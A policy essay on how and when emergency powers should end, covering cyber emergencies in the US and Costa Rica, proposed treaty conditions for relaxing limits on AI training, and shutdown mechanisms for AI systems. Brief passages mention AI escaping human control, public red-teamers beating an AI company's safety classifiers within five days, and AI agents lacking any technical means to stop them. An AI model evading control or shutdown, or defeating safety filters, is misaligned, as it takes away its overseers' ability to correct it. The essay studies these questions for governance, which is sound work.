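The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses emergency directives to tell federal civilian agencies what to do about a particular flaw or attack, often within days. In January 2026 it retired ten directives from 2019 to 2024, the most it had ever retired at once, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. CISA said the directives had achieved their purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* adds that agencies had either finished the required work or now had to do it under a standing rule, Binding Operational Directive 22-01. That rule sets strict deadlines for patching flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant*.

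This is a small example of moving emergency measures into ordinary rules, and it worked because each directive was a list of tasks. An agency can finish updating its servers even if the attackers never stop. CISA can also issue a new directive when it needs to, as it did in September 2025 over flaws in Cisco security devices that could survive both a restart and a system upgrade.

The retirements were slow, however. In January 2019, the oldest of the ten directives gave agencies ten working days to check whether anyone had tampered with the records that direct traffic to their websites, but it was retired only seven years later. The standing rule dates from November 2021, so some of the others had probably been redundant for about four years. The delay did little harm because finished tasks put no burden on anyone. It would have mattered more if the directives had given officials a power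 they could keep using, such as permission to disconnect other people's equipment.

### Costa Rica's emergency

In April 2022 a ransomware group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the attacks spread to almost thirty public institutions. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and signed a decree the same day declaring a national emergency throughout the public sector. The decree put the presidency in charge of the response and made it easier to move money between public bodies.

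Costa Rican law limits emergencies to events that ordinary powers cannot control, so the government had to explain why an attack of this kind qualified. In its decree, printed in the official gazette La Gaceta (2022), it argued that cyberattacks may be foreseeable in general, but nobody can foresee the scale or technique of a particular one. This reasonably distinguishes the 2022 attacks from the everyday risk of hacking.

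The end condition is drafted less carefully. Under Article 6, the emergency ends once the country has completed the response, rehabilitation and reconstruction phases and the work described in Article 2. The national emergency commission must also support the decision with a technical opinion. But Article 2 covers everything needed to "contain, solve and prevent new attacks". A government can never finish preventing new attacks, so a strict reading of Article 2 would have made the emergency permanent.

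Some of the repairs reached a recognisable end. The social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, suffered a separate attack at the end of May 2022. By October it had restored every system it considered essential, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rican Social Security Fund Fully Recovers After Cyber-Attack* (2022). The emergency lasted longer. In March 2023 the United States offered $25 million for cyber defence, part of it for a centre to monitor government networks. A 2024 decree from MICITT, Costa Rica's science and technology ministry, set rules for spending the money and cited the emergency as part of its legal basis.

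Costa Rica's cyber emergency was over by June 2025. Estado de la Nación's *Evolución, comportamiento y causas subyacentes del riesgo de desastre en Costa Rica* (2025) lists seven emergencies in force that month, six for storms and floods and one for migration. Exactly when and why the cyber emergency ended is unclear. The 2024 decree suggests that it was still in force that year, though a government can cite a declaration after it has ended.

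Attacks had not stopped. In late 2024 The Tico Times' *Cyberattacks on Costa Rican Institutions Raise Concerns* (2024) described a new wave of them, including one that disabled the migration agency's website for 72 hours, though airports and border posts kept working. Officials must have either treated the emergency as only the damage from 2022, regardless of what Article 2 required, or decided that the remaining risk no longer justified special powers. Both are sensible grounds, and the decree would have been better if it had stated one of them at the start.

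Costa Rican law also limits the reconstruction phase of any emergency to five years, after which the emergency commission must recommend ending the state of emergency. The government still decides, but to continue it, the government would have to reject its own experts' recommendation.

### The power-grid emergency returns

The United States has declared two emergencies over its power grid, with more than five years between them. President Trump declared the first in May 2020 because he feared that foreign-made equipment might let an enemy interfere with the electricity supply. That December, the energy department used it to ban some utilities from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended the emergency order when he took office, the department withdrew the ban in April 2021, and the emergency lapsed on 1 May.

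On 26 August 2026 President Trump again declared an emergency over the grid. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the new order as a significant expansion of the first. The new order allows the energy secretary to block purchases of foreign-made equipment linked to countries under an American arms embargo, among others. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, notes the order's warning about hidden ways into such equipment. The secretary can also order utilities to disconnect or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether this would make the supply less reliable.

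The text published by The White House has no end date and no condition for ending the emergency. The energy secretary is to send Congress "recurring and final reports", but nothing determines when the final report is due. The emergency will lapse on 26 August 2027 unless the president renews it.

One of the stated reasons for the new emergency will make it hard to end. According to the order, the threat has become more acute partly because data centres, artificial intelligence and factories have made the country more dependent on electricity, so a successful attack would do more damage. That is probably true, but this dependence will grow with the economy, so the same reason will justify the emergency even more strongly in 2030.

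The same order provides the basis for a better end condition. It requires the energy secretary to identify risky equipment and recommend how to list, isolate, monitor or replace it. The power to order replacements could end once utilities had replaced or isolated every item on the list, and Congress would have to review any remaining items by a set date. New purchases would still need rules, but these could be ordinary purchasing rules, and the order already calls for proposed changes to the federal ones within 180 days. The main difficulty is that the secretary could keep adding equipment to the list, so items added after the first year might need someone else's approval.

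### Choosing what to count

A broader cyber emergency needs a broader measure, such as the number of attempted attacks, the number that succeed, the time victims take to recover, or the share of known flaws that organisations have patched. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country publishes the following figures (invented here) for its public services.

| Measure | Spring | Autumn |
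|---|---|---|
| Attempted intrusions per week | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% | 0.5% |
| Successful intrusions per week | 20 | 50 |
| Average time to recover | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Hours of disruption per week | 240 | 150 |
| Known flaws patched on time | 70% | 90% |

Attempted intrusions have risen tenfold and successful ones by 150 percent, but disruption has fallen by more than a third. A minister who wants to keep emergency powers can cite the rise in attempts, while an opponent can cite the fall in disruption.

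The number of attempted attacks is the worst basis for an end condition. Attackers control that number and can raise it with almost no effort, since a single program can test thousands of computers in an hour. The count also depends on the definition of an attempt, because a program that tries a hundred passwords on one account could be counted as making one attempt or a hundred.

Successful attacks are a more direct measure of harm, but victims often discover them late. In the SolarWinds case, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software in early 2020, and nobody noticed until December. A rule that ended an emergency after six months without a detected intrusion could have ended it that autumn, while the hackers were inside several federal departments. Better detection also raises the number of known intrusions at first, because the government finds ones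 it used to miss.

Officials can measure time to recover without waiting for an attack. An electricity operator could shut down a control system without warning on a quiet night and see how long its engineers take to restore it from backups. A drill like this also avoids masking, because it tests what would happen without the emergency measure. But the result depends on what counts as recovery. Costa Rica's social security fund had restored its essential systems within about five months, but restoring every system might have taken much longer. Recovery time also doesn't account for stolen data, which nobody can make secret again.

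Defenders have the most direct control over the share of known flaws patched, but this indicator is also the least complete because it leaves out flaws that only the attackers know about. An organisation can improve its score by patching a hundred unimportant computers while leaving the one that runs the power station unpatched. Inspectors could reduce that problem by counting only the systems that essential services depend on.

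Recovery time and patching are probably the best pair of measures for deciding when to end an emergency power. They measure whether a country can cope by ordinary means, which was also part of the test in the *Greek case*. Under this approach, a country could end a cyber emergency while attacks continued, provided that its essential services had shown in drills that they could withstand such attacks and recover from them.

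A drill shows how well people cope with the attack its designers imagined, but a real enemy might disable the backups first or attack fifty operators on the same night. This is a good reason to let outside testers design the drills and to keep a quick way of declaring a new emergency. It is a weaker reason to keep the current emergency in force, because an unforeseen attack could come at any time, so waiting for that risk to pass would mean never ending it.

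### The baseline in late 2026

Any of these thresholds can quickly become outdated, as AI-assisted attacks showed in 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that many attackers were using cheap open models or buying illicit access to better ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

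Japan's published figures suggest the scale of the change. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Suppose Japan had passed a law in April that ended an emergency power once reports stayed below 250 a month. That threshold would have looked generous at the time, but at October's rate, reports would have exceeded it within five days.

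Nobody could tell that autumn whether the rise in breaches was temporary or a new baseline. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, so the number of breaches may fall back as they catch up. It may also stay high because attacks have become permanently easier, in which case a threshold from the spring would be below the new baseline.

The British finding also supports measuring defences. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the new attacks, a tenfold increase in attempts is mainly a reason to make sure organisations take those precautions. Emergency powers would add little, except where an essential service cannot be protected in time.

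But faster attacks also change what counts as a good defence. When CISA introduced its standing rule in 2021, it generally gave agencies two weeks to patch a newly listed flaw. An agency that meets that deadline may still be exposed if attackers now need only two days to exploit the flaw. The deadline would have to keep up with attackers, so somebody must keep revising part of the end condition during the emergency. To avoid a repeat of the border trigger, the law could set the revision dates in advance and assign the revisions to a body that does not hold the emergency power.

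## What would count as the end of AI risk?

A country can decide that it is able to live with cyberattacks, because a drill this year is a fair guide to how it would cope next year. Officials have much less evidence for making that decision about advanced AI, because nobody has yet built or tested the model that matters most. Developers build each generation of models to do more than the last, and a more capable system can do more damage if people misuse it or lose control of it.

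A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Suppose every new model has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, and 30 models have been released without one. A statistical rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure to get the highest chance consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence. In this case, the chance could be as high as about 10 percent per model. To show that it was below one in a thousand, developers would have to release about 3,000 models without a catastrophe. This calculation still overstates the evidence for safety, because it assumes the next model will be the same kind as the earlier ones.

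Experts also disagree about which danger has to end, so, as with Argentina's crisis, the end date depends on what people think the crisis is. Some fear AI systems that escape human control and might cause human extinction. Others worry more about engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence or mass unemployment. Faster vaccine production might deal with the pandemics while millions of people were still losing their jobs.

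### Eight treaties and how to leave them

Most proposals to limit AI focus on the limits themselves, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses when those limits should loosen. It describes a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The cap rises once a relaxation condition is met, and the agreement ends permanently once a termination condition is met. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main reason to comply is that cheating would damage a country's reputation.

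Finke looked for precedents in eight arms-control and environmental agreements. None specifies what would show that it had achieved its aim and could end. They mostly cover how long the agreement lasts and how an unhappy member may leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has used the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |
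| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, in 2003, though other members dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, effective 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and its Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
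| START, on nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

A ban on anthrax weapons doesn't need an end condition, because keeping it forever sacrifices little. A cap on AI training, however, would also hold back medicines and other benefits that governments want. The closest parallels are probably the treaties that limited warships and missile defences, which some signatories still hoped to build. Both treaties ended because a member withdrew.

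The American sanctions law on apartheid South Africa is a better model because it listed what had to happen before the sanctions would end. The Montreal Protocol is another. It requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, using scientific evidence, and lets them adjust the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They have mainly used this procedure to tighten the limits, but the members of an AI agreement could use it to loosen theirs.

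### Four tests and seven options

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only if the risk really has fallen, even when companies with money at stake are trying to meet it on paper;
- verifiability, meaning that all signatories can tell whether it has been met and trust the evidence;
- preservation of sovereignty, meaning that a state has a plausible way out if its view of AI changes;
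- precedent, meaning that similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

Finke grades seven options but does not add up the grades. The last column gives a rough total, counting high as 3 points, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weighting the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order of importance.

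| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 21 |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 19 |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 18 |
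| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 17 |
| Leaving the conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | – |

The grades are doubtful because they put an absence of incidents in second place. Finke warns that a lack of incidents under the cap may not show that development without it would be safe. This is another case of masking, since the cap would stop anyone from building the systems most likely to cause a disaster. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage incidents. Finke cites one count of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of which involved malicious actors. It is often unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer was to blame, so the "high" grade for verifiability is also generous. With low accuracy and medium verifiability, this option would score 15 and come last.

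A smaller inconsistency is that Finke rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in the text but medium in the table. A bigger problem is that Finke recommends writing the conditions later, which is the only option without a grade for accuracy. Omitting the grade is honest, because nobody can assess conditions that do not exist yet, but it means the recommended option has not passed the test Finke considers most important.

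Verifiability should probably rank higher too. If only reputation holds the agreement together, a government has to be able to show that another one raised its training limit too soon. An accurate condition that Washington and Beijing interpret differently could break the agreement, just as an inaccurate one could.

### What preparedness might mean

Progress in preparedness is the strongest candidate for marking the end of AI risk because it concerns the danger itself. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, from cyberattacks to lost jobs. It is hard to decide how much progress is enough.

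A council of experts could estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if the agreement made catastrophe substantially *less* likely, but Finke presumably meant the opposite. Even the corrected rule would leave scientists to decide how much danger is acceptable, and governments might refuse to sign on those terms.

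A council could answer narrower questions more easily. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that researchers extract the procedures a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that they obey safety rules. A condition based on such proofs would be very accurate, but Finke notes that many developers regard them as out of reach. Another research programme tries to list every concept an AI system uses to produce its answers, so that people can explain what it does. Its researchers have not agreed on a precise test of success.

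Misuse is easier to test. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Finke reports that testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking them, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A relaxation condition based only on the private test would have been met before the public challenge showed that the filters could be beaten. The law would have to specify who may attack the system and for how long, much as a trigger for a cyber emergency has to specify who designs the drills.

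Finke doesn't recommend relying on any one of these conditions, since none would deal with every risk. For example, a model that won't explain how to make a virus could still put millions of people out of work.

### Five years, two years and four months

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The signatories would then decide whether to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

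The idea of writing the conditions later comes from the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments did not know enough to set limits, so they committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion. The limits would begin at once, and the signatories would work out how to relax them afterwards, when they could also see how the limits affected safety research.

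The four-month notice period addresses the fear that a country outside the agreement will acquire enough chips to match its members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when its rival started building could leave in time to respond. About 28 percent of the 86 other international agreements in Finke's comparison have shorter notice periods. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

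The weakest part of the plan is that the agreement ends if the signatories agree on nothing, so any government that wants to be free of the cap can refuse every proposal. A lapse is the safer default for most emergency powers, but an AI cap is closer to unemployment benefits, because a lapse would remove protection against the danger. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase without the others. The treaty could also extend the cap automatically for the two years while members kept their right to leave.

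A fixed cap would also loosen over time. Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a limit on computing power. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of capability. After five years, the same cap would allow a model that would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much computing power at the start. The new organisation would therefore need the power to propose lowering the cap as well as raising it, or the limits might loosen substantially before anyone had met a condition.

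### Consensus, consent or never

Other proposals state their conditions at the outset. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Finke quotes three of the paper's conditions for ending the restrictions: an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

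The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

Both documents rely on scientific consensus, but neither specifies how many scientists must agree, or which ones. Finke suggests a survey of American and Chinese experts, but expects it would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. The Statement's second condition, public support, has no equivalent among Finke's seven options. Public support bears on how much risk is worth taking, which scientists cannot decide for everyone else, but it isn't evidence that a technology is safe. A referendum could measure it, though the result would depend heavily on the wording.

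Some people would prefer a limit on AI with no end condition. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre's argument for never developing certain levels of AI capability. A treaty that set such a limit could still end, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree. One party normally cannot leave alone unless the treaty allows it. A fundamental change of circumstances is an exception, and Finke thinks the most likely example is a country outside the agreement that is about to overtake its members. It is doubtful that this would qualify, because the exception covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone who negotiated an AI treaty would have foreseen this one.

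Critics can object that the listed conditions also amount to a permanent ban, because nobody will ever meet them. A few determined dissenters can prevent a consensus. A global AI project would need cooperation that may be unprecedented in scale, and any country that the treaty required to join could keep the limits in place by staying out. The limits might also slow the research needed to lift them, because researchers could not study the systems they were trying to make safe.

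Supporters of the ban can reply that it should continue if nobody can show superintelligence to be safe. This is a good answer if the condition is unmet because the danger is real, but not if even a safe system could not meet it. Commercial aviation, for example, could never prove that no airliner will crash, but it could meet a limit on the accident rate. Drafters could test a condition for lifting the ban by describing in advance a result that would be good enough and asking whether a safe system could achieve it.

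Relaxing the limits in steps, as Finke envisages, would also make the conditions easier to meet. Evidence from models at the present limit is a better guide to models trained with three times as much computing power than to models trained with no limit. Steps would help less if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between one level and the next.

### Running a company's threshold in reverse

Several AI companies have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Finke encourages them to turn their conditions for releasing a model into sufficient conditions for relaxing an international limit. That would be a big change, because the existing conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

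A threshold for declaring the end of AI risk would have to measure safeguards rather than a drop in capability, because AI models do not become less capable from one generation to the next. Once a company's models can help someone build a weapon, its later ones will probably be able to do so too. The threshold might be six months in which outside testers try and fail to get weapons advice from a model known to be capable of giving it.

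Another difficulty is that a risk threshold can be met by progress that is expected but not yet observed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

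An expectation of danger can be enough to impose a safeguard, since a company that waits to observe the danger may wait too long. Removing a safeguard should require observation, because a company that wants to train a larger model has a strong incentive to expect that it will be safe, and relying on that expectation would be reckless. Observations also cover only existing models, so they can justify lifting restrictions on those models but are much weaker grounds for letting someone train the next one.

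Somebody also has to check the observations. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal Anthropic data for an assessment it published on 5 November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

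This is a good argument for an outside certifier, but the public saw only part of METR's case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The Chinese government would hardly relax a treaty limit because an American organisation had seen evidence it could not share. Inspectors from both countries would probably need access to the same data under strict secrecy. Governments accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Finke attributes to their strong fear of nuclear war.

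### Emergency law that already reaches AI

No such treaty exists, but American emergency law already covers part of the AI industry. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over American investment in Chinese technology with military or surveillance uses, including advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 ban Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI developers, for instance if the developer is training a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

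This emergency concerns China's technological progress more than the safety of AI, which makes its end even harder to define. The president can renew it every August, and no finding about China's technology would require him to let it lapse. The 10²⁵ threshold is fixed while developers keep using more computing power, so the ban can reach more companies without a change to the rule. In December 2025 Congress wrote controls on such investment into ordinary law, which may eventually make the emergency unnecessary.

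The Defense Production Act of 1950 expires sooner. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, pay for new industrial capacity and collect information from businesses, mostly without declaring a national emergency. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used the Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports Trump's view that the Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models.

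Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the date to 11 December, alongside extensions for grain inspection and passport fees. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap funding law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it in early September. On 5 December the new deadline was six days away.

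A longer renewal has support in both parties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to modernise the Act. The bill would also broaden the Act's definition of national defence, with more emphasis on public health. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have already stretched that definition so far that they turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Whether or not Congress renews the powers, the deadline follows the budget calendar, so they could lapse while AI is still dangerous or continue after it is safe.

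Trump's AI orders of 2026 do not appear to add an emergency power. The one on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cites only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general terms. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use that name for whatever the law already defines as artificial intelligence. The article mentions no emergency power or end date. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

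The change of name could still matter to anyone who drafts a limit on AI, because the government now uses "super intelligence" for a category that includes spam filters. A ban modelled on the Statement on Superintelligence would have to define the systems it covers by what they can do, and the condition for lifting the ban would need the same definition.

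## What would make the return of decisions from AI automatic and real?

Emergency powers can give an AI system decisions that people used to make. A government that does this for the length of a crisis needs an end condition that returns those decisions to people without a new political fight. By the time the crisis fades, the operator will have reorganised its work around the system, and officials will be nervous about switching it off.

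### Rozenshtein's argument

In his 2025 lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI will enlarge presidents' emergency powers. Courts usually defer to a president who invokes an emergency, so in his account the main limit on these powers was that wars and crises ended. He says AI removes that limit because it helps attackers more than defenders, which keeps the threat permanently high.

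He imagines a foreign power using AI to attack the electricity grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the systems, and the government expands them in the next emergency. Congress reacts too slowly to prevent this, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer. He also says the president's own AI systems may soon help decide what counts as an emergency.

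The history is the weakest part of the argument. The lecture describes past emergencies as rare and limited in time, but it also counts more than 40 that were still in force. AI would therefore worsen the old habit of leaving emergencies in force rather than break a system that worked. The argument also depends on courts being more predictable than they are. The lecture cites the emergency tariffs as an example of presidential power, but four months later the Supreme Court ruled that the statute didn't allow them.

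The prediction that nobody will dismantle the systems is harder to dismiss, because software keeps running until someone changes it. An official whose legal authority lapses at least has to decide whether to break the law.

### Permissions that expire by themselves

An optimist would argue that software makes an expiry date easier to enforce. Michigan's governor kept issuing Covid orders for five months after her authority under one law ran out. But engineers can build an electricity switch that rejects any command whose digital key has expired, so nobody would need to go to court to enforce the deadline.

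*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general system for ending AI agents' authority automatically. Each agent would carry a credential showing who is responsible for it, what it may do and until when. Other organisations' software would refuse to deal with an agent whose credential had expired or been withdrawn. Any agents working under it would also lose their authority, and a device that had lost contact would stop at the limits already set for it. A log would record when the legal authority ended and when the system stopped, so anyone could measure the delay.

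One objection to an expiring key is that somebody can always renew it. Many websites' security certificates last 90 days or less, and software renews them without human review. Decisions also don't return to people if the condition for returning them is never met or officials always waive it. An expiring key would not have closed the Campbell coal plant, because the energy department would have issued a new key every 90 days.

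Software can't make officials let a permission end, as the sceptic says, but the optimist is right about what can happen once it ends. An Australian tracing app shows how differently those two stages can go.

### Australia's tracing app

In April 2020 the Australian government released COVIDSafe, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other so health officials could trace the contacts of anyone who tested positive. It is a rare example of a crisis system with a legal mechanism for shutting it down that somebody later used, though it wasn't an AI system and made no decisions.

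The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* required the health minister to set an end date once satisfied that the contact-tracing app was either no longer required to control Covid or no longer likely to be effective. The minister first had to consult the Chief Medical Officer or a national committee of health officials, or consider their recommendations. The second ground is unusual and useful because it would end a measure that had stopped working even if the danger had not lessened. But the Act set no deadline for the minister to consider either ground, and required only a report on the app every six months.

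Once the minister had set a date, the health department had to stop collecting data, withdraw the app, delete everything in the central store and tell users. The app's legal framework would lapse 90 days later.

The minister signed the Australian Government's *Privacy (Public Health Contact Information) (End of the COVIDSafe data period) Determination* (2022) on 31 July 2022, on the grounds that the COVIDSafe app was no longer required. The Chief Medical Officer had recommended this, according to *Privacy obligations regarding COVIDSafe and COVID app data* (2022) by the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator. The data collection period ended on 16 August.

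The regulator, the OAIC, then checked the work. Its *COVIDSafe assessment 5* (2022) found that on the final day the department had cut the connection between phones and the data store and released a version of the app that could no longer collect data. On 30 September the department deleted the store and all its back-ups, including registration details, encrypted IDs and the records of phones that had been near each other. It kept only aggregated statistics, which archive law required it to keep. The department's only failure, a small one, was not clearly telling all users that the app could no longer collect data.

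The shutdown was thorough but late. No user who tested positive uploaded data between 16 November 2021 and 15 May 2022, so the minister could probably have ended the app months earlier for being ineffective. The delay came at the step the law left to the minister's judgement, while the steps that followed automatically took about six weeks.

COVIDSafe was also easy to end because nothing depended on it. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to require anyone to use the app or to refuse them work, entry or services for not having it. Israel's emergency was hard to end partly because ministries had based ordinary rules on it. An electricity operator would find it much harder to keep its work independent of an AI system that makes decisions every day.

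### Loosening and tightening in Utah

Utah is handing some medical decisions to AI in stages, without any emergency. In October 2026 it approved a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI system write initial prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

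Besides meeting the test on patient numbers, a medical AI system normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work, and missing a benchmark "stops the advance", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office can also end a pilot at any time. A pilot may run for 12 months at first, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions.

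Most of these rules are for loosening oversight or ending the pilot. A rule for moving back a stage needs its own numbers, which are harder to choose because a small sample contains few mistakes even when something has gone wrong. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 2 percent of the system's prescriptions, and a software update raises this to 10 percent.

| Prescriptions checked each week | Return to full review after | False alarms while the rate is 2% | Chance of noticing a 10% rate in any one week |
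|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 disagreements | One in about 17 weeks | 61% |
| 50 | 4 disagreements | One in about 56 weeks | 75% |

The larger sample is better in both respects, but it takes two and a half times as much of the physicians' time. A good rule would also return the system to full review after one serious injury, or after a major update, since the first 500 patients provide evidence only about the old version.

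An earlier Utah pilot shows why it matters who can order that return. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article from the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

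The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has met the board to work through the board's concerns. It also lists two changes to the Doctronic agreement. The system must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before that group can move to lighter review, and two drugs are off the list. These are real improvements, but the board could only recommend a suspension, and the office that approved the pilot also decides whether to extend it.

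### Proposals for revoking an AI system's authority

Recent legal proposals deal mainly with AI systems that misbehave. Blycha and colleagues list the events that would cancel an agent's credential, including a breach of its terms, the expiry of the contract behind it, an order from the person responsible or from a binding authority, an unauthorised update, and unregistered copying. If stopping the agent completely would cause heavy losses, the system could instead narrow what the agent may do.

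The end of a crisis is not on the list. A government could use this design by writing an end date or an attack threshold into the agent's contract, but would have to choose the date or threshold itself. The proposal is untried, and the paper lists testing it in practice as an open question.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system or service, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume. Some leave the decision to stop to the company. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. Vietnam's law lets public authorities suspend a system after a serious incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary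 of Homeland Security order a shutdown after specified incidents.

An AI system that kept working well after a crisis had passed would probably not trigger any of these rules. They apply when the system has become dangerous, whereas an end condition has to depend on whether people still need the system.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was conceivable but some necessary part was missing, and in 506 cases the missing part was legal authority. That result depends partly on a decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. But for AI agents that act with little supervision, the technical means to stop them were missing in 30 of 35 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that the electricity operator needs a working way to switch the system off as well as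 a good law.

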